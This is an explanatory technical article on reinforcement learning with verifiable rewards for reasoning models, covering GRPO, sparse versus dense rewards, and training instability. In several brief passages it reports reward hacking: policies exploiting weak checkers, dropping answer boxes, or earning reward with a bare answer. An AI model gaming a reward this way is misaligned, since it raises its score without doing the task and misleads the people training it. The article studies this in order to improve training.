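# Sparse correctness rewards in reinforcement learning for chain-of-thought reasoning: why dense shaping is added and what it costs

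## How a language model is trained on right-or-wrong answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a computer program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the model is then updated to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The training data must include problems and a way to check the answers, but it doesn't need worked solutions. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming.

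A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, samples one, appends it and repeats. In reinforcement learning, the model is called a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Here the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. Before answering, a reasoning model writes out its working, called a *chain of thought*. One complete sample, including both the reasoning and the answer, is called a *rollout*.

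### The training loop

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, experimented with a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students. It asks how many ordered pairs of integers $(x, y)$, both between −100 and 100, satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The answer is 117. Training on such a problem goes like this:

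1. The trainer gives the problem to the current policy and samples several rollouts, say eight. Sampling is random, so they differ. One might factor the left side into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$, count 67 pairs that make the first factor zero and 51 that make the second zero, subtract one because the pair (0, 0) is in both counts, and reach 117. Another might do all of that, forget the subtraction and end at 118. A third might go wrong in its first line.
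2. A checker finds the final answer in each rollout, usually in a place that the instructions prescribe, such as a box, and compares it with the reference answer.
3. Each rollout receives a *correctness reward*: 1 if the checker accepts the answer, 0 if it does not. The rollout that ended at 118 gets the same 0 as the one that failed at once.
4. An update changes the model's weights so that the successful rollouts become more probable and, in most versions, the failed ones less so.
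5. The loop starts again with new problems and the slightly changed policy.

Davis and Recht (2025) argue in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that most reinforcement learning of language models is a variant of this loop. They also point out that it is close to ordinary supervised training. The update is the same as for training on written solutions, except that the model wrote the solutions itself and each one has a weight.

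The Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI used the loop to train R1-Zero, a model it described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, so each update used 512 rollouts. The run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later.

### The objective and the policy gradient

Write $x$ for a problem, $y$ for a rollout, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the policy with weights $\theta$ produces $y$ when given $x$, and $r(x,y)$ for the correctness reward. Training looks for weights that make the following quantity as large as possible:

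$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term inside the brackets is the expected reward, averaged over problems from the training set $D$ and over rollouts from the policy. Since the reward is 1 or 0, the expected reward on a single problem is the probability of solving it, called its *success rate* $p$. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) reaches the same expression by treating each token as an action. Reinforcement learning generally adds up the rewards for every action, but here every token before the last earns zero, so the sum equals the score for the finished rollout.

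The second term is optional. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It is the average, over text sampled from the current policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the text's probability under that policy and its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly drift is penalized. According to Clay and colleagues, the penalty is meant to keep the model's language fluent and to limit *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its measured reward without doing the intended task better.

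The penalty's weight, $\beta$, is a judgment call. DeepSeek's earlier *DeepSeekMath* (2024) set it to 0.04. R1-Zero used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the current policy every 400 steps, so that a long run could move far from its start. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left the penalty out. DeepSeekMath took its reward from a trained model, while the later two used a checker, which gives a policy fewer ways to hack the reward. That may explain some of the difference in penalties, though the runs also differ in many other ways.

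To raise the success rate, the trainer needs its gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights raises it fastest. The checker is a program and has no derivative. A line of calculus gets round this, using the fact that $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, p(x)=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

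This is the *policy gradient*, and the algorithm that applies it in plain form is REINFORCE, which Williams published in 1992. The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own rollouts, so a handful of samples gives an unbiased estimate of it. The checker enters only as a number that multiplies each term. And because the probability of a rollout is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

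$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

A single score for the rollout therefore turns into a push on every token in it.

With rewards of 0 and 1, plain REINFORCE learns only from successes, because each failure's term in the gradient is multiplied by zero. It is also noisy. On a problem that the policy solves nine times in ten, it reinforces nearly every rollout at full strength, even though success was expected. The usual remedy is to subtract a *baseline* $b$, an estimate of the expected reward, from each reward $r$. A fixed baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged because the probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to one whatever the weights are, so the terms containing $b$ cancel on average. The difference $r-b$ is the *advantage*, or how much better the rollout did than expected. On the nine-in-ten problem, a success has an advantage of 0.1 and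 a failure has an advantage of −0.9.

### Group relative policy optimization

The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second network, which learns to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. This network is typically about as large as the policy. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) estimates that removing it roughly halves the memory and compute of training. The reward is also hard to predict from a partial solution because, as DeepSeek-AI observed, a long chain of thought may later revise or contradict its own beginning. When DeepSeek-AI compared the two methods on MATH, a collection of competition problems, PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting than the alternative without a second network, and came close to it only after careful tuning.

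That alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. GRPO samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose two of the eight rollouts on the AIME problem end in 117. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each success has an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, and here two times 1.73 equals six times 0.58 before rounding. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) does this with groups of eight, so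 the same rewards would give advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

The weight of a success depends on how rare it was:

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A group in which every rollout succeeds, or every rollout fails, gives no update at all.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. In a rollout that reached 117, the factorization, the counting and any irrelevant remark between them all get +1.73. In the rollout that ended at 118, the correct factorization and the mistake that led to the wrong answer both get −0.58. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a token in a long rollout changes the policy less than a token in a short one with the same advantage. Singh and colleagues write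 the update without that division.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes what training maximizes. Davis and Recht derived the objective that corresponds to each choice of weights. Plain REINFORCE maximizes the average success rate. GRPO, in the limit of large groups, maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the success rate on a problem. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so a small gain on a problem with a success rate of 1% or 99% counts about five times as much as the same gain on a problem at 50%. A policy that always answers correctly maximizes both objectives, so the choice mainly affects which problems improve first. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer GRPO's rescaling, or any other, to the plain success rate.

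Generating rollouts is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one large batch. R1-Zero's training, for example, generated 8,192 rollouts at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches. By the later updates, the policy has changed from the one that generated the rollouts. The standard correction, which GRPO takes from PPO, multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's and *clips* that ratio. Once the probability has moved more than a set amount in the direction the advantage favors, the term stops contributing to the update. Singh and colleagues avoided the problem by making one update per batch and then sampling new rollouts.

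### Why the checker looks only at the answer

Earlier reinforcement learning for language models aimed at helpful and harmless conversation, and its reward came from a *reward model*, a network trained on human judgments of which response is better. With a checker, nobody has to collect preferences or train a reward model, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) treats as central to the method's appeal. Checking needs no GPU memory. Running submitted programs against tests does take time, but DeepSeek-AI hid most of the delay by checking some rollouts while generating others.

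The more important reason is that a policy optimized against a trained reward model tends to exploit that model's errors. If the reward instead depends on matching a reference answer of 117, the policy can do little to earn it except write 117. When DeepSeek-AI used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. The company used no trained reward models for reasoning tasks, and in the last stage of training R1 it added preference rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

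Checkers still have gaps. A program can pass a weak set of tests without being correct, and a model can guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts weak tests as the only way the method fails, but about 22,000 of R1's training questions were multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, where a blind guess earns the reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Singh and colleagues' default checker graded the last number in the text when there was no boxed answer, and their models gradually stopped boxing answers during training. A stricter checker fixed this without lowering accuracy.

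The need for a checkable answer also limits which tasks the training can cover. DeepSeek-AI excluded mathematical proofs from R1's data because their correctness is difficult to determine, and it found it hard to construct reliable rewards for tasks such as writing.

A correct answer does not prove that the reasoning before it was sound. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) gives a theorem about GRPO to argue that rewarding correct answers still favors sound reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer, $\beta$ (not the KL coefficient) the probability that an unsound one does, and $p_c$ the share of rollouts whose reasoning is sound. The mean reward is $p_c\alpha+(1-p_c)\beta$. A sound rollout's reward exceeds that mean by $(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)$ on average, so its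 expected advantage is positive whenever $\alpha>\beta$, even if sound reasoning is rare at the start.

The assumption is reasonable for a question like the AIME problem, where a guess is rarely 117. It is less reasonable for multiple choice, where guessing raises $\beta$ and narrows the gap. The theorem also applies only to averages, so training still fully reinforces a rollout that reaches the right answer by luck, including its mistakes.

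### From written solutions to DeepSeek-R1

Models had usually been taught mathematics by supervised fine-tuning, in which they learn to reproduce worked solutions. *DeepSeekMath* began with supervised fine-tuning on 776,000 problems and solutions, then applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions. The GRPO stage raised its 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *Tulu 3* (November 2024) replaced the reward model with a checking function and named the method RLVR, but trained with PPO rather than GRPO. The paper describes RLVR as a simpler form of earlier work on "bootstrapping" a model's reasoning.

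*DeepSeek-R1* combined GRPO with rule-based checking in January 2025, and *Nature* published the work that September. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero without supervised solutions, on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning limit what a model will try. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The reward did not depend on correctness alone, because DeepSeek-AI gave equal weight to putting the reasoning and the answer inside prescribed tags. OpenAI's o1 came earlier, and *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists it with R1 and Kimi k1.5 as the pioneers of the approach.

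The AIME figures are *pass@1*, the probability that a single rollout is correct, which DeepSeek-AI estimated by averaging over 64 rollouts per problem. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a policy that solves a problem one time in twenty has a pass@64 of about 96%. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote among rollouts but left pass@k unchanged, which suggests that the policy became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but did not learn to solve new ones.

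A third quantity, *entropy*, measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities $p_i$ are. It equals $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, and when it is low, the policy's samples vary little. Reinforcing successful rollouts tends to lower entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports one run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

Variety matters because a correctness reward can only select among the rollouts a policy produces. Davis and Recht note that if none of them is correct, no refinement of the policy gradient will help. If one is correct, thousands of tokens of reasoning still receive only a single number. Developers have responded with *dense rewards*, which score individual steps or give partial credit. A dense reward is called a *shaping term* when it supplements the correctness reward to guide learning and is not itself the goal.

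Early results conflict on whether denser rewards help. Small search agents did better when trained with a reward for partial overlap with the reference answer than with a reward for exact matches, even when they were evaluated on exact matches. But Singh and colleagues found that a step-by-step reward performed much worse than plain GRPO once they accounted for the computation it used. It remains unclear whether denser reward terms make a reasoning model's training more stable or teach the model something other than how to get the answer right.

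## What it means for a correctness reward to be sparse

People call a correctness reward sparse for three reasons. It is always late, because the checker gives no score until the rollout ends. It is always coarse, because a score of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information. It is also rare when the problem is hard for the policy, because few rollouts then earn a 1.

Fixing one of these problems does not necessarily fix the others. For example, giving partial credit at the end of a solution makes the reward less rare and less coarse, but it arrives no earlier.

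### Late rewards and rare rewards

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, call the lateness of rewards *temporal* sparsity and their rarity *spatial* sparsity. They built an analytically solvable model in which the two can vary independently. An agent trained with REINFORCE moves through a $D$-dimensional space toward a target, choosing $M$ velocities, one per time step. Its reward depends mostly on where it ends up and follows a bell curve centered on the target, so an agent that stops far away gets almost nothing. Narrowing the curve makes success rarer, and increasing $M$ puts more actions before the reward.

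Let $d$ be the distance between the target and the point where the untrained agent ends up on average. Measure it in units of the target's effective width, which includes the agent's random exploration. For large $d$, the time needed to learn grows as

$$t_*\propto\frac{e^{d^2/2}}{d^2}$$

Doubling the distance from 3 to 6 makes learning more than 100,000 times slower. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it does not depend on $M$. The late reward only adds a second, quickly converging phase, in which an agent that already hits the target straightens its path to save effort. Exploring more widely when the agent is further away makes the rare reward less of a problem, because learning time then grows with the cube of the distance instead of exponentially.

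In this model, then, rare rewards slow learning, but late ones hardly do. I would be cautious about applying the finding on late rewards to language models, and Vastola and Rajan are also cautious, as they do not claim that the model explains every environment. The model follows the average update, so it leaves out sampling noise, which is the main problem to expect from a late reward that scores every token alike. Each time step also has its own parameters, whereas a language model uses the same weights for every token. Finally, the untrained agent's endpoints are equally scattered however many steps it takes, so it is no less likely to succeed by chance on a longer task.

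Success becomes rarer as a chain of thought gets longer. Suppose a solution takes 40 steps, the policy gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. The success rate is $0.95^{40}\approx0.13$. At 99% per step it would be 67%, and at 90% it would be 1.5%. A modest difference in reliability per step therefore separates a problem the policy usually solves from one it almost never solves. Reasoning models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so their real success rates fall more slowly than this.

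### Groups with nothing to compare

GRPO gets no update from a *uniform group*, one in which all rollouts succeed or all fail. If the $G$ rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, all of them succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The two cases exclude each other, so

$$P(\text{uniform})=p^G+(1-p)^G$$

The average size of the differences follows from a similar calculation. Let $\bar r$ be the fraction of the group that succeeds. With rewards of 0 and 1, the variance within the group is $\bar r(1-\bar r)$. The mean of $\bar r$ is $p$ and the mean of $\bar r^2$ is $p^2+p(1-p)/G$, which gives

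$$\mathbb{E}[\bar r(1-\bar r)]=p-p^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{G}=p(1-p)\,\frac{G-1}{G}$$

For groups of eight, the formulas give these values. The last column is the information per rollout, which the next part explains.

| Success rate $p$ | All eight wrong | All eight right | Expected variance | Bits per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | under 0.01% | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 43% | under 0.01% | 0.079 | 0.47 |
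| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.219 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | under 0.01% | 43% | 0.079 | 0.47 |

The formulas give the same result for success rates of 10% and 90%, but the lost updates matter much more at 10%, because the policy still has most of the problem to learn.

GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so every mixed group has a variance of exactly 1, whatever its ratio of correct to incorrect answers. The expected variance then equals the probability that a group is mixed. At $p=0.01$ that is about 8% of its value at $p=0.5$, compared with 4% without the division. The division gives rare successes more weight, but most groups on a hard problem still contribute nothing.

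Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, prove both formulas and calculate the success rate below which more than half of groups are uniform. This threshold is 8.3% for groups of eight, 4.2% for groups of 16 and 2.1% for groups of 32, so doubling the group size only halves it. In one of their runs, a 3-billion-parameter coding model's success rate fell to 2% after its entropy collapsed. By the formula, 85% of its groups would be uniform at that rate.

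That 85% is probably too low. Aphale and Liu put the average success rate over many problems into a formula that holds for one problem at a time. Because the formula's curve bends upward, a mixture of easy and hard problems produces more uniform groups than you would expect from the average success rate. In the extreme case, a policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has an average of 50%, but every group is uniform.

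More rollouts make a hard problem more likely to produce a mixed group, with both correct and incorrect answers, but the number needed can be large. *Knapsack RL* (2025) rearranges the formula to calculate how many rollouts give a certain chance of a mixed group. At a 1% success rate, a 50% chance takes 69 rollouts and a 90% chance takes 230. At a 0.1% success rate, a 90% chance takes about 2,300. Some trainers instead choose problems by their success rate.

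Even when a rare success occurs, it may be a bad example. Suppose that sound reasoning always reaches the right answer and unsound reasoning reaches it 1% of the time. If 30% of rollouts use sound reasoning, about 2% of the successes come from unsound reasoning. If only 1% of rollouts use sound reasoning, that share rises to about half. A lone success gets the largest advantage possible in its group, whether or not its reasoning was sound.

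*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of damage. It grouped training problems by how many of eight rollouts the starting model got right. Medium problems gave the largest gains and hard ones the smallest. Easy and medium problems together worked better than the full dataset. Training on a single hard problem sometimes improved accuracy on other problems and sometimes pushed it below the starting model's. In one harmful case, the checker rewarded the model for answering a geometry question with the correct number, "40", and no reasoning.

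### Bits per rollout

The one-bit limit comes from information theory. The information in a right-or-wrong outcome is its entropy, in bits:

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a pass/fail reward reaches its maximum of one bit when the success rate $p$ is 0.5. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) calculates that a group with one success in eight carries about 0.54 bits per rollout. On a problem with a success rate of 1%, failure is so predictable that each rollout carries 0.08 bits, and eight together carry less than one bit.

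A whole training run therefore gets very little information from its rewards. For *LoRA Without Regret*, the AI company Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 problems from MATH with 32 rollouts each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. Supervised training gets a signal from every token, so Thinking Machines estimates that reinforcement learning gets roughly a thousandth as much information per token when rollouts are thousands of tokens long.

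If reinforcement learning has little to store, training a small number of weights should be enough. The company tested this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weights and trains a small added set, the adapter, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. With an 8-billion-parameter model, an adapter of rank 1, with about 3 million parameters, reached the same peak performance as training all the weights. This fits the estimate, although it shows only that the change to the model can be small. A reward with more bits might still have produced that change sooner.

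Counting bits also doesn't explain why reinforcement learning often improves a model within a few dozen updates. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that the few bits from a correctness reward all concern the task, while most of what a model learns from predicting text has little to do with solving the problem. It also says that supervised training on a model's own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though it provides a signal at every token. If the number of bits were what mattered, the supervised method should work much better.

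I find the argument persuasive as a warning about dense rewards. Scoring every step provides more bits than scoring only the answer, but the extra bits are useful only if they relate to getting the answer right. The essay accepts that the scarcity of bits still limits reinforcement learning. It can move a model a short way toward a task but cannot teach it language from scratch, and it needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

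### A flat objective

Larger groups reduce the number of uniform ones. But suppose a trainer could sample without limit and compute the gradient exactly. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient would still be tiny wherever rewards hardly vary. For a problem $x$ with expected reward $V(x)$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\|\le 6L\,\gamma\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

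Here $L$ is the maximum length of a rollout, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's raw next-token scores change with its weights, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's rollouts. With a correctness reward, $V(x)=p$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The bound shrinks as $p$ approaches zero, even though the policy then has the most room to improve.

A language model turns raw scores into probabilities with a softmax, so changing the score of an unlikely output shifts its probability only in proportion to how likely it already is. As a result, when the probability $p$ of a correct answer is small, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to $p$. GRPO partly makes up for this by dividing the gradient by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is roughly $\sqrt p$. The result still goes to zero, but more slowly.

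Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in seven text-generation datasets, using the older models GPT-2 and T5. In three of the seven, the outputs for many inputs all earned nearly the same poor reward, and reinforcement learning raised those rewards little. Raising the learning rate, sampling more randomly or adding a reward for entropy did not solve the problem, but a short round of supervised training helped. On some datasets, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

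A later paper put a limit on speed. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least of the order of

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\,r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where the variance is that of the reward under the starting policy, averaged over the training problems. If the variance is 1,000 times lower, this minimum time is ten times longer. The proof has to rule out a gradient that starts small and quickly grows, and it does so by showing that the higher derivatives are small as well.

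The same paper proves that a policy can learn arbitrarily more slowly from a perfectly accurate reward than from a very inaccurate one. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, a trained reward model sometimes gave better results than the true reward it was meant to approximate, because its scores varied more. A correctness checker on a very hard problem has much the same weakness as the perfectly accurate reward in the theorem, because its scores are correct but nearly all zero.

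This is the best theoretical argument for adding denser terms, but it has limits. Razin and colleagues studied rewards for human preferences, not checked answers, and their result about inaccurate rewards assumes a policy with a separate parameter for every possible output. Variance alone is also not enough, since random scores vary a great deal but contain no information about correctness. The paper also notes that a less accurate reward is easier to hack.

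### One movie quote and one competition problem

Clay and colleagues tested how a policy's starting success rate interacts with the density of its reward. In the simpler of their two tasks, a model had to produce a particular movie quote. They used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models and fine-tuned two versions of each, so that one was more likely to produce the quote and the other had zero probability of producing it.

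The sparse reward was 1 for a reply containing the quote, with up to half taken off for extra text, and 0 for any other reply. The dense reward used edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the reply into the quote. Dividing this by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score. The unaltered models produced the quote this often:

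| Model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

With a starting rate of 3.5%, the sparse reward worked, but only after about 40 steps without visible progress. When the starting rate was below 0.5%, the dense reward did better, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model still reached only 7%. Neither reward worked from a starting rate of zero, which is a little surprising because edit distance gives some credit to almost any text. Perhaps the model's replies were all about equally far from the quote, so the dense reward hardly varied either.

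The versions that began with a higher success rate learned well from the sparse reward. Even the smallest, which started at 8%, reached 92.5%. Of these versions, the 1.7-billion-parameter one produced the exact quote less often when trained with edit distance than with the sparse reward, probably because edit distance rewards a near miss almost as much as an exact match. The quote has 68 characters, so a reply with one wrong letter scores about 0.985, and fixing that letter adds little reward.

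The second task was the AIME problem from the previous section, whose answer is 117. Here the policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a 32-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning for the dense reward. It looked for five milestones:

- choosing a valid algebraic approach (0.05)
- finding the relationships between $x$ and $y$ (0.05)
- applying the limits of −100 and 100 correctly (0.10)
- counting the pairs correctly in at least one case (0.15)
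- subtracting the double-counted origin (0.25)

Later milestones earn more so that the policy does not settle for the easy early ones. An answer of 117 earns 1 regardless of milestones. The near miss of 118 earns 0.6. Repetitive reasoning that does not reach the right answer costs 0.3, and leaving out the answer box costs 0.5, though the total never falls below zero. Clay and colleagues measured success over 128 rollouts:

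| Version of the model | Before training | After sparse reward | After dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made more likely to succeed | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unaltered | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

For the unaltered model, the difference between 10.2% and 92.2% is far too large to be sampling error. The judge and the edit-distance reward each scored a rollout only once, after it had ended, so both dense rewards came as late as the sparse ones. The improvement must therefore have come from making rewards less rare and less coarse, which agrees with Vastola and Rajan's model.

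A low starting rate does not fully explain why the sparse reward stalled. Qwen2-7B began the quote task at 3.5%, slightly below the 3.9% on the AIME problem, and learned it almost perfectly, so there is no single success rate below which sparse rewards fail. One possible reason for the difference is that the quote is the same short string every time, whereas correct solutions to the AIME problem can differ in many ways, so reinforcing one may raise the probability of the others less.

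The experiment's conditions were also close to ideal for dense rewards. It used one problem for both training and testing. The researchers knew the solution, wrote the milestones to match it and set a separate score for the most likely wrong answer. Doing this for thousands of problems would take a lot of work, and a judge without such guidance would make more mistakes.

The suppressed model's average dense reward climbed to about 0.6 while its success rate stayed at zero. Clay and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model was relearning the intermediate steps. But 0.6 is also exactly the reward for answering 118, or for reaching all five milestones and still getting the answer wrong. The policy may have learned most of the solution, but the added reward for finishing it may have been too small.

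### Sharpening or learning

Clay and colleagues present their result as evidence against a popular view that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. They attribute this view to Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which used pass@k to compare models before and after training. The trained models did better with only a few attempts, but the original models caught up as the number of attempts grew. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier reported something similar.

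Chen and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *coverage principle*, in 2025. Coverage is the total probability a model assigns to good responses before reinforcement learning begins. According to this principle, pretraining prepares a model for later training mainly by making good responses likely enough to sample. The failures under sparse rewards in both tasks fit the principle well.

The success under the dense reward does not refute Yue and colleagues. The original model already solved the AIME problem in 3.92% of attempts, so its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts was $1-0.9608^{64}\approx92\%$. After training with the dense reward, it solved the problem in 92.2% of single attempts. This improvement is very useful, but it is the kind the sharpening view predicts. Clay and colleagues found that the trained model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed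 from the reference solution, but they don't show that the original model could never have produced them.

A better test would start with a model whose success rate is zero, and every such model in these experiments stayed at zero. The paper's conclusion that dense rewards can teach behavior with "vanishing support" in the original model is therefore too strong. Dense rewards can help a great deal when the model already succeeds occasionally, even if rarely.

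Sharpening can happen even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Clay and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, and its scores on mathematics tests rose, as Shao and colleagues had found in 2025. They suggest that a random reward falls most often on the answers a model already tends to give, and this model's usual answers were often right.

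The same kind of training lowered the GSM8K accuracy of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, from 86% to about 32%. A rise in accuracy therefore isn't enough to show that a reward taught the model anything. An experiment on dense rewards needs a comparison run, preferably on more than one family of models.

### Mazes and colored paths

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares sparse and dense rewards over many more problems. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to solve puzzles by generating a video of the solution, which a program then checked. In Maze, the video draws a path from start to goal. In FlowFree, it connects pairs of colored dots with paths that fill a grid without crossing. The model had already been trained on solutions with supervised learning before they applied a version of GRPO with groups of 16.

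Rewarding only complete success raised the success rate on Maze from 66.1% to 72.9% over 1,000 steps. On FlowFree, the rate began at 2.4%, ended at 2.5% and never rose above 2.6%. If every FlowFree puzzle were equally hard, about a third of the groups should still have contained both successes and failures, and so produced an update. More likely, the model could solve a few easy puzzles and almost never solved the rest, so fewer groups produced an update than the average success rate suggests.

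Zhu and colleagues also trained with dense rewards. For FlowFree, these gave partial credit for valid paths, intact endpoints, connected colors and the share of the grid filled. The model solved 7.9% of the 1,000 test puzzles, instead of about 2.5%. For Maze, the dense reward gave credit for a connected path and penalized crossing walls. Success reached 72.2%, slightly below the result with the sparse reward. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the sparse and dense runs were equally long, so small differences are weak evidence. The gain on FlowFree is stronger evidence, because 1,000 steps with the sparse reward had produced almost no change.

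## What instability means here and how much of it comes from sparsity

With a sparse reward, the FlowFree model's success rate stayed near 2.5% for 1,000 steps. Other training runs improve for hundreds of steps and then lose most of their progress within fifty. Researchers use the word "instability" for both, which makes it hard to test the common claim that sparse rewards cause it. At least five different failures go by that name:

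| Failure | What happens | Measurement that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Too few groups produce an update, so the policy barely changes | Share of uniform groups |
| Noisy updates | Updates swing between tiny and huge, and accuracy jumps around | Gradient norm, the size of the gradient at each step |
| Falling entropy | The policy's samples become more and more alike | Average next-token entropy |
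| Entropy surge and collapse | Next-token predictions suddenly spread out and the reward crashes | Entropy and reward, plotted together |
| Length drift | Rollouts grow until they hit the token limit, or shrink until little reasoning is left | Average length, and the share of rollouts that hit the limit |

Sparsity causes stalling almost by definition and makes updates noisier, but it explains much less about collapse. In the best-controlled experiments, some runs collapse and others do not, even though the reward is exactly the same.

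### Too few mixed groups

*Minerva* (2026), which covers training for cybersecurity analysis, tracks stalling with the *zero-solve fraction*, the share of problems on which no rollout in the group earns reward. This is more informative than the share of uniform groups, which also includes groups in which every rollout succeeds, and those are not a concern. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, raising the group size from 8 to 12 lowered the zero-solve fraction, but adding training on verified solutions to the problems the policy could not solve lowered it more.

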